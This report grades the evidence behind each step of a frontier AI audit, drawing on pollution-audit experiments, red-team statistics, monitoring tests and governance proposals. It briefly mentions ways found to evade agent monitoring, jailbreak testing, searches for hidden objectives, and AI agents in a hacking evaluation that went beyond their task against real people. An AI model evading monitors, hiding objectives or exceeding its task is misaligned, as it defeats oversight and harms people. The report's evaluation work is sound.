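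Governments have since copied parts of the bundle. Gujarat began using software in 2015 to assign auditors at random across the state, at a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network. The case study doesn't report how accurate audits have been since then. National rules issued in August 2025 by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They still mention audits assigned by a project's own developer. We can't infer from the results in Gujarat how well a partial version works.

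### From hundreds of factories to a few AI companies

The Gujarat result is indirect evidence about AI. The researchers warn that it may not apply to other sectors, although they believe that third-party audit markets everywhere have the same underlying conflict of interest.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer. Many of their staff know people at the developers or might want to work there. Random assignment would stop a developer from picking its own auditor, but it can't remove these ties. A new auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a lot of time and effort, but longer assignments would also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

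Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. The engineering colleges used the same reliable instruments as the auditors, so a large discrepancy pointed to a careless or dishonest report. Repeating an AI audit can expose invented results, but if both teams use the same insensitive search, they may both miss the same problem. To test the search itself, an oversight body could give auditors a model with a planted fault, without telling them which of their assignments is the test. An ordinary back-check would be enough for simpler claims, such as a benchmark score or the date of a release decision.

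The size of the problem may also differ. Auditors in Gujarat routinely made up numbers, but nobody has measured how often AI auditors distort their reports. If most AI auditors are honest but lack good methods, independent payment will achieve much less than it did in Gujarat.

Finally, the plants faced a regulator that could shut them down. Illinois's fines for skipping an audit are small relative to the revenue of the companies the law covers. The voluntary accord of September 2026 has no comparable penalty.

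### How developers respond to outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what companies and governments did after outsiders reported a problem. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 211 of these findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those meet its criteria for significant risk.

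For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The study establishes that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a finding. This result is useful on its own and doesn't require a comparison group. The study doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, because a company might fix a fault quietly to avoid publicity, or fix it without crediting the people who found it. The other 25 findings don't prove that the evaluations made a difference either, because the companies' own staff may already have known about those problems.

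Measuring the effect of reporting a fault requires a comparison group of unreported faults. Evaluators should report serious faults immediately, but they could report a random half of the minor ones at once and hold the rest back for three months. If more of the reported faults have disappeared by then, reporting caused the difference.

### New York City's bias-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check each year whether the tools select people of different sexes, races and ethnicities at different rates. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools, but they don't have to stop using a tool that does badly.

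For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 applies only if a hiring tool largely replaces or heavily influences human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report on its website could therefore be breaking the law or be exempt, and the researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in court. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

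In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The audit was effectively a back-check on the regulator, though the violations it found were potential, not proven.

Both studies are about compliance, so neither can show whether hiring became fairer. To find that out, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the law, in New York and in similar places without such a law.

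*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% interval 2% to 18%). The inspectors worked for the government and could issue fines, so the result supports inspection backed by penalties more than it supports private audits.

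### Interviews and documents

Safety inspectors usually look around the site, talk to workers and read records, and the California study can't separate the effects of these activities. AI auditors who review a company's governance rely mainly on interviews and documents.

Charnock and colleagues argue that staff know about unwritten practices, and that auditors can compare what staff say with the official account. Documents can show that a safeguard passed its test only because the attacks were weak. But staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels auditors can't see, and a company that knows when auditors are coming can prepare its files. These arguments are sensible, but Charnock and colleagues don't report error rates.

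The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026. In an embedded assessment, an evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. One METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found a bug that left some agents unmonitored and a way to avoid monitoring by changing a single setting. METR considered some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The assessment is a good argument for giving evaluators this kind of access, but these discoveries came from testing the systems, so they provide little evidence about interviews.

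Psychologists have tested whether interviewers can tell when someone is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which people judged others' honesty without special equipment or training. On average, they recognised 47% of lies and wrongly called 39% of true statements lies. If an auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that a manager is hiding something, and the manager then seems honest, the formula for clean results gives:

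(0.2 × 0.53) / (0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 18%

An auditor's impression of a manager's honesty is almost no evidence of whether the manager is honest. Most of the studies of how well people judge honesty involved strangers with little at stake, but it would be risky to assume that auditors do much better.

Interviewers do better when they already have evidence. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006), 82 police trainees questioned people about a staged theft. Some had learned to hold back what they knew until the suspect had given a full account. Those trainees judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. This was one small experiment by researchers who had helped to develop the technique. Still, an AI auditor could easily apply the idea by reading the incident log before asking a manager an open question about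 past incidents, then comparing the answer with the log.

Much of the evidence on financial auditing comes from counts of discovered frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them and external auditors only 3%. Nobody knows how many frauds remained hidden or how many the prospect of an audit deterred, so the 3% doesn't measure how likely an external audit is to detect or deter fraud. But the gap between tips and audits is large enough that AI auditors should probably give staff a confidential way to contact them, as well as interviewing the people management puts forward.

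### Labels for the organisational steps

| Step | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses together | Partially supported | One randomised experiment, in pollution control |
| Random assignment alone | Heuristic | No separate test in Gujarat |
| Payment by someone other than the audited company, alone | Partially supported | Correlation in factory audits |
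| Rotating auditors | Partially supported | Correlation in factory audits |
| Cooling-off periods | Heuristic | Precedents in other industries |
| Accreditation | Heuristic | Gujarat's certified auditors still missed most violations when nobody checked their work |
| Re-examining a sample of audits | Partially supported | Part of the Gujarat bundle |
| Judging honesty by impression in an interview | None: tests show that it fails | Accuracy close to chance |
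| Checking interview answers against documents | Partially supported | One small experiment with staged thefts |
| Document review alone | Heuristic | Argument and experience |
| Publishing findings so that companies act on them | Heuristic | Few documented responses, and no comparison group |

The Gujarat bundle gets the same label as most techniques for finding hidden objectives, but the evidence that it causes an improvement is stronger. The experiment covered hundreds of working factories under a real regulator, and the researchers measured the pollution as well as the reports. By contrast, the 2025 auditing game involved four teams and one artificial model. The weakness of the Gujarat evidence is that it comes from pollution audits rather than AI audits.

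An experiment on AI audits would have to adapt the design, because only six companies signed the accord. There are 20 ways to choose three of them for a new system, so even if the system had no effect, those three would do better than all the others one time in 20. Researchers could instead randomise claims within each company. An independent body would choose the auditor for half of the claims and the developer would choose for the other half, while a third team repeated a random fifth of the tests in both halves. Twenty claims per company would give 120 in total, though claims from the same company would not be fully independent.

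## A complete audit protocol, labelled step by step

Medicine, security, engineering and forensic science all grade their practices against written criteria, but they don't grade the same thing.

| Scheme | What it grades | Error rates required? | Evidence kept apart from strength of advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE (medicine) | Certainty about an effect, then the recommendation | No | Yes |
| Common Criteria (security) | Depth of an examination | No | Doesn't rate evidence for methods |
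| IEC 61508 (safety software) | Strength of advice to use a technique | No | No |
| PCAST (forensic science) | Accuracy of a method | Yes | Mostly, since judges decide what to admit |
| AI Assurance Levels | Depth and independence of an audit | No | Doesn't rate evidence for methods |

The procedure below combines PCAST's demand for measured error rates with GRADE's separation of evidence from advice.

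### The labelling procedure

Two raters should follow these instructions separately and then compare their answers.

1. State the purpose. Write down what the step should achieve, in a form that a test could show to be false. "Test the safeguards" is too vague. "Find any attack that would cost a skilled outsider less than $10,000" is specific enough to fail. France's AI evaluation institute gives similar advice to evaluators with few resources, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They should first ask which decision the work will inform and which results would change it.
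2. Collect the tests. Look for planted-fault tests, comparisons of audits with and without the step, and studies from other fields. Ask for unpublished failures too, and record who ran each test and what they stood to gain.
3. Rate the tests. For a step that detects faults, record the sensitivity, the false positive rate, their intervals and the number of inconclusive results. For a step such as auditor independence, record how much it improved the accuracy of the audits.
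4. Note indirectness. Compare the tests with a real audit in four respects: the model, the fault, the auditors, and the time and access they had. A large gap in any of these rules out the top label.
5. Assign the label. "Empirically validated" requires tests by at least two groups with no stake in the result. For a detection method, the calculations for hidden objectives suggest about 72 different faults and 59 sound systems. One usable test earns "partially supported", and a step without any is "heuristic". In doubtful cases, choose the lower label. If good tests show that a step fails, drop it.
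6. Set the strength of the recommendation. It is strong if nearly every audit should include the step, and conditional if that depends on the claim or the cost. Anyone who strongly recommends a heuristic step must give a reason, such as a low cost or a possible catastrophe.
7. Fix an expiry condition. Name a date and an event, and review the label at whichever comes first.

Instructions that nobody would sensibly dispute, such as naming the version of the model, need no label.

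### What a clean safeguard test can show

Auditors red-team a model's safeguards, such as refusals and filters, by attacking them as a malicious user might. A successful attack is called a jailbreak. Auditors can run a fixed list of prompts or use attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a fixed list of prompts can establish. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the arithmetic. If a model answers a share p of prompts harmfully, and the prompts are independent, the chance that n prompts produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely cited list of 520 prompts.

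| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that all 520 prompts come back clean | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean run on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence that the model fails on fewer than one in 100 prompts of this sort, but hardly any evidence about a failure rate of one in 10,000. An auditor can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

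Real lists are less informative than the table suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template produces 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones (520/3.4). As a rough approximation, the chance of missing a failure rate of one in 100 then rises from 0.5% to about 21%.

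The prompts may also differ from those attackers use. Kaur compared two popular lists with 9,089 real questions from users and found that the lists covered a narrow range, different from that of the users' questions. But most users aren't attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it isn't clear whether the lists resemble what attackers write.

Developers seldom publish the numbers needed for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. None of the nine reported how closely related the prompts were. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for example, counted harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each. Users receive answers one at a time, but readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers was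 harmful.

Skilled attackers who adapt can provide much more evidence, but their attempts are easy to overcount. An expert who bases each of 100 attacks on the result of the last has run one trial, not 100. A second trial would need a different attacker, or a fresh start with no shared information.

What a clean trial is worth depends on the two numbers used throughout this report, sensitivity (s) and the false positive rate (f). A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by:

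(1 − s) / (1 − f)

In one of Kaur's invented examples, the attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean trial cuts the odds of a fault to a ninth of what they were. If the attackers also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a clean trial only cuts the odds to two-thirds. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, so a reader can't judge from that rate alone how much a clean result means.

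To measure s, researchers need a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. Using one amounts to running a planted-fault test. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against these models.

### Comparing attacks and safeguards

Reports often rank safeguards by attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are meaningless. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems, though their criticism applies to both flattering and unflattering results.

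Two rates can be compared only if they describe comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another fails the first condition. So does comparing red-teaming studies when one counts single attempts and another counts a success if any of several attempts works. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the first study would report 5%, and the second would report about 64% if it allowed 20 independent attempts.

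The second condition can fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Some programs only search an answer for certain phrases, so they may count a useless answer as a success because the model didn't refuse, or miss a harmful answer because it begins with an apology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that results depend on who the attackers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds they attempt and whether the model has access to tools. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators who get only one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but measuring the effect of time would require giving similar teams different amounts of it to find the same known weaknesses.

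*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes another approach and estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different requests. This measure suits the threat better than a success rate, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The search tries attacks at random. If it finds no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI reports a lower limit on the cost instead of calling the model secure.

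For example, if 300 random attacks at $10 each all fail, the share of attacks that would work is probably below 1%, the upper end of a 95% interval. An attacker who searched the same way would then need at least 100 attempts on average, costing at least $1,000. The tester has spent $3,000 to establish that $1,000 limit, which doesn't apply to an attacker with a better search method.

FAR.AI found that protection varies greatly between companies and between kinds of misuse. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same pattern, and safeguards have improved.

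### Labelling the step, and where raters disagree

Suppose both raters write down this purpose for safeguard testing: if a skilled outsider could find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons by spending less than $10,000, a competent audit team will find one within three weeks. They collect the studies above but assign different labels.

The first rater chooses "partially supported" because red teams find real weaknesses in commercial models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Two organisations have also found a similar pattern of strong and weak protection, which suggests that their tests measure something real.

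The second rater chooses "heuristic" because the step's stated purpose is to find a jailbreak whenever an easy one exists. A count of discovered weaknesses leaves out those the testers missed, and neither organisation's findings show the test's sensitivity, the share of existing weaknesses it detects.

The second rater is right about the purpose as written, but the first has good evidence for a different one. They should split the step and label each use:

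- Showing that a weakness exists: partially supported. Other people can repeat a successful attack, although they still have to check that the answer is actually harmful.
- Estimating how often a model fails on prompts like those in a list: partially supported. The statistics are sound, but nobody has established how well the lists represent real attacks.
- Showing that no cheap universal jailbreak exists: heuristic, until someone measures how many known weaknesses audit teams miss.

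The raters could still disagree after a good experiment. Suppose that researchers weaken the safeguards of 20 models in different ways, and audit teams find 15 of the weaknesses. The sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 91%. The first rater might consider the experiment close to a real audit. The second might object that real weaknesses are those the developer's own testing missed, so they should be harder to find than planted ones. There is no formula for how much indirectness this adds, so the raters should publish both opinions and use the lower label until someone repeats the test with real weaknesses discovered after a model's release.

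They would agree more easily on the recommendation. An easy jailbreak could help someone kill many people, and a few weeks of testing is a small burden by comparison, so they would strongly recommend the step despite its label.

The label should lapse when researchers discover a new family of attacks, or after a year at the latest. A result for a particular model should lapse sooner, whenever the developer changes a filter. Whoever sets that condition also has to consider how fast the developer can respond. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds an argument that a model with safeguards keeps the risk of a large-scale harm below a threshold. The argument gives the developer one month to notice and correct a problem, but the paper calls that month an arbitrary placeholder. An auditor who borrowed the argument would need to replace the month with a response time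 the developer had demonstrated in a drill.

### The ten steps

This table applies the procedure to the whole audit. When a step has several techniques or uses, the label column separately lists those that differ most.

| Step | Label | Best evidence | Main weakness | Test that would raise the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixing scope and claims | Heuristic | Security certificates whose narrow scope could mislead buyers | No comparison of audits with and without a written scope | Give readers both kinds of report and count their wrong conclusions |
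| 2. Obtaining access | Partially supported | Agents caught more harmful adaptations when they could read the training data | Small data sets and artificial faults | Give similar teams different access to the same large models, with and without planted faults |
| 3. Choosing tests | Partially supported for measuring knowledge, heuristic for predicting harm | About half of 445 benchmarks offer some evidence of validity | High scores came with no clear benefit in a large trial with novices | Check across several models whether scores predict novices' success in a laboratory |
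| 4. Elicitation | Partially supported | Larger token budgets raised scores across several fields | The clearest cases come from hacking | Have outside teams try to bring out abilities that experts know a model has |
| 5. Testing safeguards | Partially supported for finding weaknesses, heuristic for a clean result | Red teams find real, repeatable jailbreaks | Unknown number of misses | Give several teams models with known weaknesses and count what they miss |
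| 6. Searching for hidden objectives | Mostly partially supported, heuristic for sabotage that looks like honest error | Experiments with 14 behaviours planted in 56 models | Artificial faults and few sound models | Have outsiders run a blind test with many more faults and sound models |
| 7. Scoring and statistics | Partially supported for automated scoring | An AI grader came close to experts on biology answers | Errors rose sharply when researchers changed the grading instructions | Measure graders' errors on answers from current models, in several laboratories |
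| 8. Reviewing governance | Partially supported for checking interviews against records, heuristic for reading documents alone | One experiment with staged thefts | Police trainees and suspects, not auditors and managers | Plant lapses in a volunteer company's records and count how many auditors find |
| 9. Securing auditor independence | Partially supported | The randomised experiment in Gujarat | Pollution audits, with four changes tested together | Choose at random which claims go to an independently appointed auditor |
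| 10. Reporting with an expiry condition | Heuristic | Security flaws that came to light after certification | No test of whether conditions trigger in time | Make harmless changes to an audited system and measure how soon the finding lapses |

No step has the top label. This is a serious gap for steps 5 and 6, where the value of a clean result as evidence depends entirely on how much the search misses. The missing label is not a concern for statistical formulas, because mathematicians have proved them.

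The recommendations don't simply follow the labels. Two of the five strong ones below are for heuristic steps.

| Step | Recommendation and reason | When to review the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Strong: costs almost nothing and prevents misreading | A test with readers finds no benefit |
| 2. Access | Conditional: deep access is costly and a security risk, so it should match the claim | A new method needs different access |
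| 3. Tests | Conditional: no single benchmark suits every claim | Most new models reach the top score |
| 4. Elicitation | Strong: a small budget can hide a dangerous ability | Each new generation of models |
| 5. Safeguards | Strong: a cheap jailbreak could lead to a catastrophe | A new family of attacks |
| 6. Hidden objectives | Conditional: a weak search may take weeks and give false comfort | A better planted-fault test |
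| 7. Scoring | Strong: checking a sample by hand costs little | A new grading model or new instructions |
| 8. Governance | Conditional: depends on which policies support the claim | A test of auditors on real company records |
| 9. Independence | Conditional: few auditors are available to assign | A trial in AI auditing |
| 10. Expiry | Strong: an outdated finding can mislead within days | A test shows that conditions trigger too late |

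A reasonable panel could change some of these labels. Someone who considers a hidden objective the most serious danger might strongly recommend searching for one, even with a weak method. That would be defensible if the report also stated the method's sensitivity, so that a clean result didn't falsely reassure anyone.

### Whether demands for evidence cause delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments can wait too long for evidence, and cites tobacco as an example. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped the company delay action on smoking. He later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

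Casper and colleagues also think the available evidence is biased, because companies disclose what suits them and researchers study harms that are easy to measure. A run of successes can also hide a danger. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. That record of nine successes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to assess risks and report the results. Weak evidence may be a reason to postpone bans, but it is a reason to pass reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce information. The paper lists 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments. In February 2025, China, the European Union and South Korea partly required these assessments, and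 the other four jurisdictions surveyed did not require them.

The case for evidence-based policy starts from the harm that acting on a mistake can do. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Forced password changes show why this matters, because many organisations kept them long after researchers had measured how little they helped. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but wants researchers to pursue them more aggressively rather than leave policymakers without them.

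The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 article set a high bar only for rules that commit governments heavily, and it also called for evaluations, red-teaming and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object mainly that it gave regulators no definite role in these measures. Both sides could therefore support a law that requires audits and publication of the results.

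A heuristic label with a strong recommendation largely addresses both concerns. Because of the recommendation, auditors test safeguards now, without waiting for the experiment that would upgrade the label. Researchers can see from the label and its expiry condition what to test, so an untested practice doesn't last for decades merely because everyone follows it. People who disagree about what future evidence will show can also agree in advance how to respond to it.

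However, this doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that a developer wants to release a model, and the only relevant audit step is heuristic and comes back clean. Kaur gives a rule for the evidence a regulator should demand. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O beforehand, the audit must multiply those odds by no more than:

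1 / (L × O)

With L = 100 and even odds, a clean result has to cut the odds of a fault by a factor of 100. If a step's sensitivity is unknown, an auditor can't show that its clean result does this. But L and O are judgements about harm and risk, and a regulator who sets L at 2 might approve the release after a much weaker test. Grading the evidence makes this choice visible, but it doesn't determine how cautious a government should be.

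Casper and colleagues also underestimate the risk that rules about process lead to audits that give false comfort. They answer objections that such rules burden developers or lead to overreach, but not this one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A law that requires audits but no account of what their methods miss could do this. Companies could also abuse the labels by citing "heuristic" as an excuse to skip a step, so the label should always appear with the strength of the recommendation.

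### Ritual, self-grading and upkeep

Auditors could also apply the labels by rote. A firm might spend two days on an elicitation method that researchers tested for two months, and still label it "partially supported". To prevent this, the label should apply only to the settings that researchers tested, and the report should list any differences from those settings. Planted faults hidden in ordinary audits would also expose such shortcuts.

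Long forms encourage box-ticking too. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for each clean red-team result. Most of the fields are useful to a specialist, but a short public version would be easier to check. It could give the number of independent trials, the number of successful attacks, the time and budget, the sensitivity on a positive control, and the expiry condition. In work that AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute favours explaining an evaluation's purpose and method openly while withholding details that could help attackers. Auditors could publish these five items without publishing the attacks.

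If the planted faults became public, developers and auditors could prepare for them, and a method's measured sensitivity would rise without the method getting any better at finding unfamiliar faults. For a similar reason, Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some test material secret. Those bodies would also have to replace it regularly.

Self-grading is harder to avoid, because the people who know a method best often invented it or sell it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a related problem in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. Companies that sell AI also design and promote the evaluations of it, and describe them in the language of formal standards. A company's own benchmark may lack the expert consensus behind a formal standard, yet its score can look just as authoritative. Inventors of an audit method should therefore supply data and answer questions, but take no part in choosing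 its label.

Upkeep will cost money, but reviewing the labels will cost far less than running new experiments. If the ten steps include 30 techniques, and two raters each spend a week a year on every technique, the reviews will take 60 person-weeks a year, a little more than one full-time job. The laboratory trial alone cost $1.9 million. Funders should start with the techniques whose label could change a decision about releasing a model.

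Changes in the tests can also make old results unreliable. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of test design. These precautions were sensible, but AISI had given the agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, so a score from a restricted test may understate what the agents could do. Raters would need new evidence before applying the old error rates.

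### Who should assign the labels

Government institutes have the most relevant skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, publishes some of its results and shares its software. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI offered to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it does not seek to mandate requirements. It also has no legal power to demand access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on developers' goodwill, which could make it reluctant to give a low label to a method that an important developer relies on.

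*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability as adequate and its transparency as higher than that of any voluntary regime. But nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before a release, and AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months. AISI also uses many of the methods that need labels, so it would be grading its own work.

Standards bodies have established procedures and international reach, but they can approve a technique without a measured error rate, and their committees include companies with an interest in the outcome. An industry body would have a more direct conflict of interest. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis,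 the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could run tests well, but its founders would have a strong interest in good labels for the tests they already pass.

An association of auditors would know which methods are practical. Its members could pool their planted faults and confidentially report the faults they missed, which no single firm has much reason to do. But they would be grading services they sell. Forensic examiners also agreed that their methods worked, and outsiders had to insist on error rates.

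Independent panels have the best chance of avoiding these conflicts. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise scientific consensus as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Governments and organisations nominate experts for the IPCC, and a bureau selects authors to balance expertise, regions and institutions. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion, not voting. If they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and can set out alternative interpretations and dissent. Several rounds of outside review follow.

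The rules on dissent would suit the labels well, because readers could see whether raters disagreed about the evidence or about indirectness. The IPCC's timetable would be too slow, since it produced six main reports in 37 years and a new model can make an elicitation study outdated within months. NeurIPS also has close ties to industry. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at its 2023 conference. Bommasani acknowledges the risk from these ties but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

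The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and finance the work through a fee that companies opt into. This could supply steady funding, but the same body should not assign the labels. If it had accredited 20 firms that used a certain method, it would be embarrassed to announce that the method misses most faults.

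A small standing panel that only assigns labels would probably work best. Government institutes and auditors would supply the tests, and standards bodies would turn the better-supported steps into detailed procedures. A pooled fund or a public grant should pay for the panel, and no company should be able to withdraw its share after an unfavourable label. Panel members would serve fixed terms, declare their ties and stay out of decisions about their own methods. The panel would review labels one at a time, as new evidence arrived.

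Nobody has tried this arrangement for AI audits, so it is itself heuristic. An inexpensive first test would be to have two separate panels label the same ten steps from the same studies. If the panels often disagreed, the criteria would need more work before a regulator relied on them.
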